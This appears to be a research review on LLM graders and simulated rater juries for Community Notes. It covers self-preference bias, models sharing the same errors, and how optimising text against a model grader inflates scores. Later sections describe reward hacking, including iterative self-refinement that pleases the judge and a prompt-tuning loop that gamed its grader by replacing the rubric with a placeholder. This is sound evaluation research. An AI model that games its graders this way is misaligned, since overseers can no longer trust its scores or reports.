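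Human ratings allow a regression, as in Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*. Three trained annotators scored each text on criteria such as helpfulness and correctness. In simplified form, the regression predicts the score from grader j as

score = a_j + β_j · h + γ_j · own + λ_F · relative

Here h is the average human score, a_j is the grader's general leniency, and β_j is how closely its scores follow human scores. "Own" is 1 if the grader wrote the text, and "relative" is 1 if another model in its family did. Each is otherwise 0. The coefficient γ_j measures self-preference, and λ_F measures preference for the rest of the family. A grader may favour long answers more than people do. If it also writes long answers, this preference can show up in the regression as self-preference. Controlling for length made almost no difference in this case.

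For some tasks, a program can check whether a text is correct. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, consider only the requirements a text fails, such as a test that a piece of code doesn't pass. They measure how often a grader wrongly marks these as met, then divide the rate for the grader's own text by the rate for text from unrelated model families. A ratio above 1 indicates self-preference.

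Self-preference is hard to measure even when the right answer is known, because a model that got a question wrong is probably also bad at judging answers to it. It may choose its own wrong answer out of uncertainty rather than self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the grader's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On a reading comprehension task, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5% of being the better choice. It gave other models' wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more, so it showed no self-preference. On general instructions, Qwen 2.5 32B gave its own inferior answers 22.3%, which was 11.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier papers, only about half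 of the results stayed statistically significant.

### How large the effect is

| Study | Graders and material | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awuni and colleagues | 4 open families; 194 general prompts | Graders from other families | All favour their family, by 3.4 percentage points (Llama) to 8.4 (Gemma) |
| Ansari and colleagues | 8 recent models; 620 medical questions | The other seven graders | All rank their own answers too high, by 1.22 places out of eight on average |
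| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | 9 models; 5,364 answers and summaries | Human ratings | Claude and GPT graders favour their families; Llama and Mistral graders don't |
| Pombal and colleagues | 12 models; 5,685 tests of code | Whether the code passes | 10 of 12 have a self-preference ratio above 1; GPT-5's is 20 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 models; 500 general prompts | Three other models | DBG score of 41.7 points for the smallest model and 2.1 for the 14B model |
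| Yang and colleagues | 20 models; 100 general prompts | Pairs of nearly equal quality | 8 favour their own text, 9 mark it down, 3 are close to neutral |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 models; a set of hard prompts | The other graders | From 38% too low (GPT-4o) to 90% too high (GLM-4-flash) |

*Play Favorites* is the most relevant of these to how graders depart from human opinion. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own text higher than the human ratings warranted, and Claude and GPT graders also favoured text from other models in their own families. Llama 3 8B scored its own text lower than warranted, mainly on faithfulness to the source. Most averages lay between 0.90 and 1, and the biases were around 0.02, which is about the same as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

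GPT-5's ratio of 20 needs some care because it compares two small error rates, as GPT-5 graded 97% of the tests correctly. To check whether a strong model's mistakes are just harder to spot, Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how difficult it was to grade. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. On health conversations, where the standard was a majority vote of five models, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of only about 4 points out of 100. The two Llama graders had ratios of 0.71 and 0.80 there, meaning they graded their own text more harshly than other models' text.

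*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that much of stronger models' preference for their own answers on checkable tasks is deserved, and that harmful self-preference persists mainly where the grader itself fails the task. Results for model families are mixed. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, frontier models showed no strong tendency to pass responses from their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama graders favoured their own families by 3.80% and 2.63%, while a Qwen grader marked its own family down by 2.78%. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that, among graders that also process images, nine of the 12 ratings Qwen-based models gave one another leaned towards the family.

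The same model can seem biased towards its own text by one measure and against it by another. GPT-4o overrated its own text compared with people but underrated it compared with other models. Both can be true if the other models overrated GPT-4o's text even more. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own text of the 20 models that Yang and colleagues tested, whereas its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, ranked its own medical answers 0.65 places too high. A bias estimate from one task or model version therefore may not hold for another. Operators also can't rely on more capable models being fairer. Larger models had smaller DBG scores, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed the strongest effect among the recent models in the medical test, at nearly three places.

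### Possible causes

One explanation is that models recognise their own writing. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each text, then split each model's own texts by its answers. On the code, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for texts the grader identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. This is only a correlation, and a text typical of a model may be both easy for that model to identify and the kind it rates highly. Naming the writers seems to matter little, since the bias fell only slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, when Ansari and colleagues labelled the answers with their writers' names. Recognition also doesn't easily explain the results of Awuni and colleagues, whose graders never saw their own text, unless models mistake related models' writing for their own.

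Graders may also favour their own family's text because it is more familiar. A language model assigns a probability to each successive word or word fragment, and it may prefer text to which it assigns a high probability. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, graders gave words in their own family's text about twice the probability, on average, that they gave words in other families' text. Adding this difference to a regression reduced the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, since shared training could make the text both more probable and more appealing. When Pombal and colleagues compared only the texts that a grader found most probable, the self-preference ratio for code was still 1.48.

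Shared style is a closely related explanation. Models acquire habits such as heavy use of lists or cautious phrasing partly in post-training, the later stage in which developers train them to follow instructions. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in a pair in the same lively style, with little change to their content, the DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. Training two different models on the same post-training data also reduced the bias of both. But post-training can't be the only source of the bias. In one comparison, Llama 3.1 8B had a DBG score of 25.6 points before post-training and only 0.2 after it.

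A grader may also favour another developer's model if that model was trained on the grader's text. Li, Sun and colleagues found this bias in graders and call it preference leakage. Suppose an operator has GPT-4o write 50,000 notes, trains a small Mistral model on them, and then uses GPT-4o to grade the Mistral model's notes. The Mistral model has learned to imitate its grader, even though the two come from different developers. To detect this, an auditor has to know where the training data came from as well as who made each model.

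### What a bonus does to consensus text

Suppose one model writes three drafts of a Community Note and a person writes a fourth. The grader predicts the bridging score perfectly, except that it adds 0.06 to anything from its own model family. The threshold for Helpful status is 0.40.

| Text | Score from real raters | Score from the grader | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 0.38 | 0.44 | Only with the bonus |
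| Draft B | 0.33 | 0.39 | No |
| Draft C | 0.27 | 0.33 | No |
| Human note | 0.42 | 0.42 | Yes |

Draft A is the best of the three drafts with or without the bonus, so a system that only chooses between one writer's drafts picks the same one either way. But the bonus lifts draft A above the human note and past a threshold it should have missed. Supernotes makes this kind of comparison when it checks whether a draft's simulated score is higher than the best existing note's.

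The bridging formula can't remove a bonus that all the simulated raters share. If only the left-leaning raters add it, half of it still goes into the intercept, assuming the two sides are equal in number and have factors of −1 and +1.

In practice, the bonus may well differ between drafts. If the grader prefers familiar wording, the most typical draft will gain the most. With a bonus of 0.04 for draft A and 0.10 for draft B, draft B would win by 0.43 to 0.42, although people prefer draft A. The medical test provides some evidence of such differences. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with about half a place less self-preference, but with about a quarter to a third of a place more in longer conversations with simulated patients. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest estimating the bias from human ratings and subtracting it. This would correct the scores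 in the table, but subtracting an average bonus from both drafts wouldn't restore draft A to first place in the example above.

Whether text reaches a fixed threshold also depends on how strict the grader is overall. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own medical answers 0.75 points lower than other graders did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. When Terra is the grader, its own text might therefore struggle to reach a threshold but still win most comparisons with other text. An operator who checks only one of these outcomes could easily misjudge the other.

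When the competitor is a human-written note, a general taste for model-written text may matter more than family. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five older models chose between human and model descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. For products, the models chose GPT-4's description over the human one 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so only 36% of the time. After adjusting for each writer's general appeal and each grader's general liking for model text, Żatuchin found that a grader's own text gained only another 1.9 percentage points (confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no extra preference for each other's text, but one pair of related models is weak evidence about families. If graders of community notes behaved this way, a grader from another family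 would give the three drafts almost the same bonus, and the human note would still lose to draft A.

### Do the findings apply to simulated partisan raters?

No published experiment seems to measure family preference directly in simulated partisan raters. Most of the evidence comes from graders prompted to give their own verdict on the quality of chat answers, summaries, code and medical advice. A simulated rater instead has to predict what someone else would think, and a model that did this well would keep its own preferences from affecting the score. However, personas made little difference to the scores of calm text in the experiment by Antelmi and colleagues, so the model's own preferences could have a large effect on the score of a neutrally worded note.

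The evidence applies even less clearly to trained predictors like the one in Supernotes. That network doesn't write text, so it can't have self-preference in the strict sense, but it could still overrate GPT-4o-mini's polished prose. The effect sizes can't be converted either, because a gain of 7 percentage points in pairwise wins doesn't correspond to any particular gain in bridging score. The 0.06 in the example is only an illustration.

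A direct test would need notes written on the same posts by people and by models from several families. Models from each family would rate the notes while simulating left- and right-leaning raters, and real people from both sides would rate the same notes. The human ratings must be kept separate by side because the two sides may disagree about a note for good reasons, whereas the studies above assume a single standard of quality. The regression from *Play Favorites* could then estimate the family bonus for each persona, and comparing the note intercepts from the model and human ratings would show how much of that bonus ends up in the bridging score.

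## Can simulated raters from opposing sides miss the same objection?

Yes, and the bridging score does not show when this happens. A shared blind spot is a fault that people would notice but both the writer and the grader miss. The early-voting note had an outdated figure, but a note can also mislead by omission. Omissions may be harder for a grader to catch because every sentence in the note can be true.

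Suppose a post claims that a county ballot measure would close a small town's hospital. A model drafts a note explaining that the measure merges two health districts and closes no hospital, with a link to the official text. The note is correct, but the larger district's board has already decided to move the town's emergency department to a city 35 miles away if the merger goes ahead. Only the local newspaper reported this decision. Voters on both sides would want to know about it, and many would mark the note down for leaving it out.

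The model that wrote the note left this out because it had no information about the decision. When the operator prompts the same model to rate the note as a Democrat and then as a Republican, neither persona objects, because a new persona gives the model no new facts about the county. Showing the grader the newspaper article might solve the problem, but the operator would first have to know that the article mattered. Even then, the model might not predict how much local people care about the distance to an emergency department.

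### Why the bridging score keeps a shared error

The effect of such an error follows from the bridging formula, without any experiment. Take equal numbers of left-leaning raters with factor −1 and right-leaning raters with factor +1, all equally lenient, and ignore the penalties on large values. If the left's average rating of a note is L and the right's is R, the formula fits both when

μ + i_n − f_n = L

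μ + i_n + f_n = R

Adding or subtracting the two equations and dividing by two gives

i_n = (L + R)/2 − μ

f_n = (R − L)/2

The intercept is therefore the average of the two sides' ratings minus the constant μ, and the note's factor is half the difference between those ratings. If the simulated ratings are wrong by e_L on the left and e_R on the right, the intercept changes by (e_L + e_R)/2 and the factor by (e_R − e_L)/2.

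Suppose real people on both sides would give the hospital note an average of 0.5, and μ is 0.2 as before. The table shows how different errors would change the note's score.

| Error in the simulated ratings | Left | Right | Intercept | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 |
| +0.4 on both sides | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0 |
| +0.4 on the left only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.2 |
| +0.4 on the left, −0.4 on the right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.30 | −0.4 |

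The shared error raises the bridging score by its full amount, lifting the note from below the Helpful threshold of 0.40 to far above it. Unlike the one-sided error, it doesn't show up in the factor. Even with the one-sided error, an operator couldn't tell from the factor alone whether the two sides really disagree.

Real raters' factors vary more than this. That variation would change how a one-sided error is split between the intercept and the factor, but not what happens to an error both sides share.

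The formula can correct for an error that affects every note. If simulated raters scored all notes 0.4 too high and the algorithm estimated μ from their ratings, μ could absorb the whole error. But a blind spot affects only some notes. If it raises the ratings of one note in ten by 0.4, the average rating rises by 0.04, so μ can absorb about 0.04 and the other 0.36 stays with the faulty notes.

Adding more simulated raters with the same blind spot doesn't help either, because it makes the final score more wrong. Under Laprevotte's formula for the penalty on notes with few ratings, a shared error of 0.4 adds about 0.21 to the intercept with 10 simulated ratings and 0.37 with 100.

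### How often models make the same mistake

The damage from this depends on how often graders make the same errors. Most of the evidence comes from questions with known answers, where researchers can tell whether graders who agree are right or wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another set of questions, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, which is closer to rating a note because it calls for judgment. They defined a model's error as its rating minus the human rating, and estimated a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of two models of average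 accuracy from different companies. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since any quirk in a person's rating enters both models' errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for the fact that two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. They call their measure chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

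κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement between two models, and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and they would pick the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so c_exp is 0.653. If they agree on 75%, κ_p is 0.28. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its top choice.

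Across 130 models, those with higher accuracy also had higher CAPA scores, even though Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. *Correlated Errors* found the same pattern with its own measure. Better models may nevertheless share fewer errors in total, because they make fewer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that separates the two effects. If two graders wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

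FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two graders each miss 30% of faults and their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, both will miss about 15% of faults. If each misses only 10% but ρ rises to 0.6, both will miss about 6%. The more accurate pair lets fewer faults through, but its second grader is less useful as a check because it misses 64% of the faults the first grader misses, compared with 51% in the other pair.

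Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and found that both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations instead of their written answers reduced this to 9.1%. The improvement came entirely from higher accuracy, because the errors remained just as correlated.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also finds shared errors in a quite different task, forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Leaving out questions whose answers the models might already have seen made almost no difference.

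*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers varied randomly around their average, and these variations were practically independent. But the models' average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65 between models, even after the researchers limited the influence of extreme values. Similarly, drawing more ratings from one model for a simulated jury will average out the random variation, but not the mistake behind all the ratings. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, also warn researchers who label political texts with models that a perfectly stable measure can be consistently wrong.

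Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model on a jury is wrong about the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

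Shared errors can also be skewed toward one verdict. On the items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, about half of the wrong verdicts were "contradiction", although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct labels.

A grader that would have given the same wrong answer as the writer is likely to mark it correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-form answers from 39 models, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. This is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues note that proving a causal link would require making a model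 less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

### Do different personas make different mistakes?

These experiments compare different models, whereas a simulated jury may consist of one model with several personas. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) provides the closest test. Three GPT-5.5 agents decided whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. One was instructed to be a sceptic, one an advocate for the claim, and one an expert in the subject. Each agent gave its verdict separately, then read the others' arguments and could revise its verdict.

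The agents' errors were still strongly correlated, especially those of the advocate and the expert. Ji then used an automated procedure to rewrite the persona prompts based on their failures. A new sceptic prompt raised the panel's accuracy by 5.8 percentage points in one comparison and 5.0 in another, but the panel still got 49 of the 120 test items wrong under every set of prompts. Ji's prompts told the agents to apply different standards of proof. A party label doesn't do that, so a Democrat and a Republican persona might well share even more errors on questions of fact.

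Personas make more difference on questions of opinion. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that persona prompts substantially widened the range of opinions from all seven models it tested. Most of the gain came from a basic description rather than from added detail. Personas may therefore raise some objections that a single neutral prompt would miss.

But simulated raters can also disagree too much. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographic profiles of people who had answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% for people and 60% to 69% for the models. Larger models exaggerated the effect of political views at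 least as much as the smallest one.

If the personas exaggerate equally in opposite directions, a good note could fail the separate limit on the factor, but a bad one would gain nothing. The greater danger may be that an operator who sees the two personas disagree about banks or gender roles takes them for independent judges, although neither would mention the emergency department.

*S²-MAS* (2026) tested whether two AI judges, DeepSeek and GLM, could detect errors, including omissions, that the researchers had introduced into descriptions of simulated people. A system had written the original descriptions from survey data. An error counted as detected if the judge's relevant score fell by at least one point. GLM detected the omission in all 24 cases and DeepSeek in only 2. Yet the judges had agreed within one point on 94% of their scores for the original descriptions, so their agreement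 there did not reveal this difference. If DeepSeek's weakness extends to notes, a jury of DeepSeek personas could unanimously approve an incomplete note.

Contradictions can expose some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answer. A model that accepts both "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that models shared in their written answers. In the rest, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so their answers were consistent. The personas in the hospital example would probably pass this test too, because approving the note doesn't contradict any information they have.

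### Similar drafts and divided readers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that if one draft omits an important fact, another will include it. Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests and compared the answers' embeddings. The average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated answers. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different developers, used some of the same phrases to describe a line of phone cases.

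However, answers to the same request should be somewhat similar. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed the data and found that even answers with different ideas had a typical similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs exceeded it about two to three times as often, so sharing a request does not explain all of the similarity. Neither team measured how similar people's answers would be. Most of the models compared time to a river, for instance, but people have also done so since antiquity.

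Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to increase variety through prompts. When they told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the embeddings became much more varied, but the number of distinct ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been due to chance. Varied wording is therefore weak evidence that drafts cover different facts.

*Artificial Hivemind* also reports a finding about graders that the reanalysis did not address. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, then compared the average ratings with scores from language models, reward models and prompted judges. The automated scores followed the human averages less closely on answers that divided the raters. Some of this drop is expected, because answers that divide people tend to have middling averages, and a correlation usually shrinks when there is less variation to predict. Even so, a bridging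 system most needs good predictions for texts that divide people. Because the comparison pooled all 25 raters, it doesn't show whether the models could have predicted each camp's ratings separately.

### When simulated groups agree on a wrong answer

A simulated group can also agree on a wrong answer. Shao used agents to replay 100 human discussions about which cards to turn over to test a rule, and the agents agreed more often than the people had. Because this logic puzzle has a correct answer, Shao could check whether the agents had agreed on the right one.

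With the original cards, the reasoning-mode agents agreed on the right answer in 84% of the 100 groups and on a wrong one in 12%. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", keeping the logic the same. The agents still reached consensus in nearly every group, but now 74% of groups agreed on a wrong answer and only 25% on the right one, so the level of agreement did not indicate whether the answer was correct.

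Members of a simulated jury usually rate a text separately, so another of Shao's tests is more relevant. When agents couldn't see one another's messages, consensus in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%. Most of the agreement in that mode therefore depended on conversation, and a jury whose members don't talk to each other might avoid it. In reasoning mode, 91% of groups agreed even without seeing messages, always on the right answer. Shao ran this test only with the original cards, so it's unclear whether agents working separately would also have agreed on wrong answers to the reworded puzzle.

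The agents also tended to abandon the views Shao had given them. In ordinary discussions, only 17% of agents in reasoning mode and 35% in chat mode kept their starting answer throughout. If a persona abandons its assigned view as easily for the model's own, it may not raise the objections of the person it represents.

Agents may behave differently on political questions, where there is often no right answer. In a small pilot on the ethics of using AI in hiring, with 20 students in five groups, Shao's agents converged less than the students did. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in a much larger experiment. The researchers recorded 697 four-person groups discussing 107 controversial topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified, and gave each agent one participant's demographic details, initial opinion and reasons. Without further training, the agents' opinions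 converged much more than the participants' had.

Chuang and colleagues then trained three small models to predict what participants wrote. This reduced the excess agreement, even on topics absent from the training data, although the agents still changed their opinions differently from people. Human data can make simulated raters less agreeable, but they can't learn from it about an event like the health board's decision unless a participant mentioned it.

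## What happens when text is optimised to please simulated raters?

A grader's errors do more damage once a system starts searching for text with a high score, because the search also finds text that the grader overrates. The grader may overrate a single note, but if a system writes 100 notes and keeps the top scorer, that note will almost always be overrated. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use the term overoptimisation for what happens when raising the proxy score past some point makes the real outcome worse.

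### How much of a winning score is real

Suppose that each draft's proxy score is Q + B, where Q is human approval and B is the grader's error. Across drafts, Q and B are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the proxy scores have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring draft of 100 has an expected proxy score of 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55. Since Q and B vary equally, each contributes half of this on average, and the draft's expected human approval is only about 1.77.

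If the error has a standard deviation of σ, and m is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, the general formulas are

expected proxy score of the winner = m √(1 + σ²)

expected human approval of the winner = m / √(1 + σ²)

| Drafts | σ | Proxy score | Human approval | Grader error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
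| 100 | 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

Writing more drafts helps, but writing a hundred times as many raises human approval by less than one standard deviation. In the last two rows, the noisier grader's winner gets twice the score but half the human approval, so a high winning score may be a sign of a bad grader. With σ = 2, the correlation between proxy score and human approval is 0.45, about what *GitSearch* found for its GPT-5.2 judge.

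By the same arithmetic, a note can pass a threshold with the simulated jury but miss it with real raters. Suppose a writer's drafts have an average bridging score of 0.30 with real raters, and the real scores and the simulated jury's errors both have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the jury picks the best of 100 drafts, the number Supernotes uses, that draft would have a simulated score of about 0.48 and a real score of about 0.39. Helpful status requires 0.40, so the note would appear to qualify easily but would narrowly miss.

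### When more drafts make the result worse

In this model, human approval never falls as the number of drafts grows, but it can fall if the grader occasionally makes an enormous error. Suppose that one draft in 1,000 happens to contain a phrase that adds 10 points to the proxy score and nothing to human approval. With 100 drafts, the chance that at least one contains the phrase is only 10%, and the winner's expected approval drops from 1.77 to about 1.6. With 1,000 drafts, the chance is 63%, so the winner will usually be a draft that contains the phrase and is otherwise close to average. The winner's expected approval is then only about 1.0, lower than with 100 drafts.

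Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than under a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider scores whose error is independent of real quality. They prove that if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, raising the score a text must reach eventually selects texts that are no better on average than texts picked at random, because nearly all of them owe their scores to a huge error. If the error's tail is light enough, real quality can instead keep rising without limit.

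Kwa and colleagues then looked at two small reward models, whose scores seemed to be light-tailed. That is mildly reassuring, but the favourable result also requires the errors to be independent of quality, a condition Kwa and colleagues think real systems violate. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) adds that, for one class of heavy tails, choosing among drafts is safer than training, because the best draft's score can grow no faster than a power of the logarithm of the number of drafts.

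Gao and colleagues had already observed real scores falling, in a sense of "real" that needs explaining. Human ratings were too expensive for the experiment, so a large reward model played the part of people and its scores counted as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and optimised text against the small models. One method was to keep the best of up to 60,000 answers. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the writer so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. With both methods, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For the best of n answers, the score followed the curve

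R = d (α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here α reflects the early gain from selection and β reflects the growing harm. The curve peaks at d = α / 2β, so if α were four times β, the peak would be at d = 2, or about 150 drafts. Independent normal error can't produce the fall after the peak, so Gao and colleagues conclude that some other kind of error was also involved. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but small models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

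The amount of human data limits how much optimisation a grader can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√( min( ln M, K ) )

where M is the number of human comparisons behind the grader and K measures how far optimisation has moved the writer's output from where it started. For the best of n drafts, K is about ln n − 1. The useful number of drafts is therefore roughly proportional to the number of comparisons, and further drafts risk overoptimisation. More data helps only slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by a factor of about 1.4. The formula fitted their experiments closely, though a large reward model again stood in for people.

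By this standard, the 2.1 million ratings behind the Supernotes jury seem like enough for 100 drafts by GPT-4o-mini, if they are relevant to those drafts. The formula also discounts comparisons that have no bearing on the texts being judged, and nearly all of the ratings are of notes written by people. It is therefore hard to know how much they help in telling the drafts apart.

### Choosing drafts and tuning prompts

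An operator can optimise text for the proxy score by choosing among finished drafts, tuning the writer's prompt, having the writer revise on the grader's comments, or training the writer on the score. Choosing applies the least pressure because the writer would have produced the same drafts anyway. With few drafts, the pressure can be very light. According to Miller and colleagues, the main AI note writer on X draws at most three drafts from each of its two writing models and keeps the best one from each. If the errors were as large as in the first row of the table, this selection would inflate the winning score by 0.60.

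To tune the prompt, the operator tries several versions on a sample of posts and keeps the one with the highest average score, as De and colleagues did with their simulated jury. This choice affects every later text. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Averaging over 100 posts reduces the noise to a tenth of its size for a single draft, but it doesn't reduce a bias, such as one toward polished prose. The comparison between prompts is therefore precise, but it partly measures how well each prompt fits the grader's bias.

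The search can also exploit faults in the software around the grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model rated computer code from 1 to 5 and another rewrote the first model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The grader then produced prose without ratings, and the program filled in a 3 for each missing rating. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the grader's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder.

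This is one practitioner's account of a prototype that searched for a better grader, not better text. An operator who watched only the average would still have recorded an improvement. Wahi's remedy is to let mechanical checks overrule a model's approval. Supernotes has one such check, a program that rejects broken links, but a program like this cannot tell whether a summary is fair.

### Revising on the grader's comments

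With revision, the writer can follow the grader's comments to produce text the grader likes, instead of finding it by chance. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early direct test of this closed loop, with people scoring the results. They started with 23 applicants' personal essays for college admission. One model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, was both author and judge, under different prompts. The judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and wrote comments, the author revised it, and the cycle ran five times.

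People scored the same essays by the same written criteria: grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style, and an overall mark. The 23 annotators had humanities degrees or taught humanities. Three of them scored each essay, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

GPT-3.5 and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. After revision, GPT-3.5 scored the essays much higher than the annotators did, and in the last round its scores levelled off while the human scores fell. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving in both sets of scores. For depth, detail and style, human scores stopped rising after one revision or declined in the later rounds. A few rounds of comments were enough to make GPT-3.5's scores diverge from human judgment, even though nobody had trained the model on those scores.

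The essays' authorship was not the whole explanation, because when Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score each essay without the preceding conversation, the scores stayed close to the human ones. They then let the author and the judge each see either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four settings and 92 sequences of essays per model.

| Earlier rounds visible to author and judge | Gap between GPT-3.5's scores and people's |
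|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Clear |
| 3 and 3 | Larger |
| 1 and 3, or 3 and 1 | Not statistically significant |

Context length can't explain this pattern, because the gap was clear when both roles saw one round and disappeared when one of them saw more. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads the model to misread the rubric the same way in both roles. If so, an operator could avoid some of the inflation by grading each draft in a fresh conversation, which takes almost no extra effort. With only 23 starting essays, though, a smaller gap could easily have gone undetected.

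GPT-4's scores were also too high, but less so, and the human scores for its later essays rose. This is only weak evidence that stronger models solve the problem, because both models are now old and the experiment involved only five rounds of revision. Results from training, where the optimisation pressure is much greater, are less encouraging.

### Training the writer on the score

A model trained on a grader's scores learns to write what the grader prefers. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), standard model judges compared sections of academic papers written by GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8 with sections written by human experts, and preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. A writer trained on those verdicts would learn to sound even more like a model. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a writer trained on a reward model's scores began to produce largely unreadable text, yet its score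 on an automated writing benchmark rose from 6.89 to 8.87.

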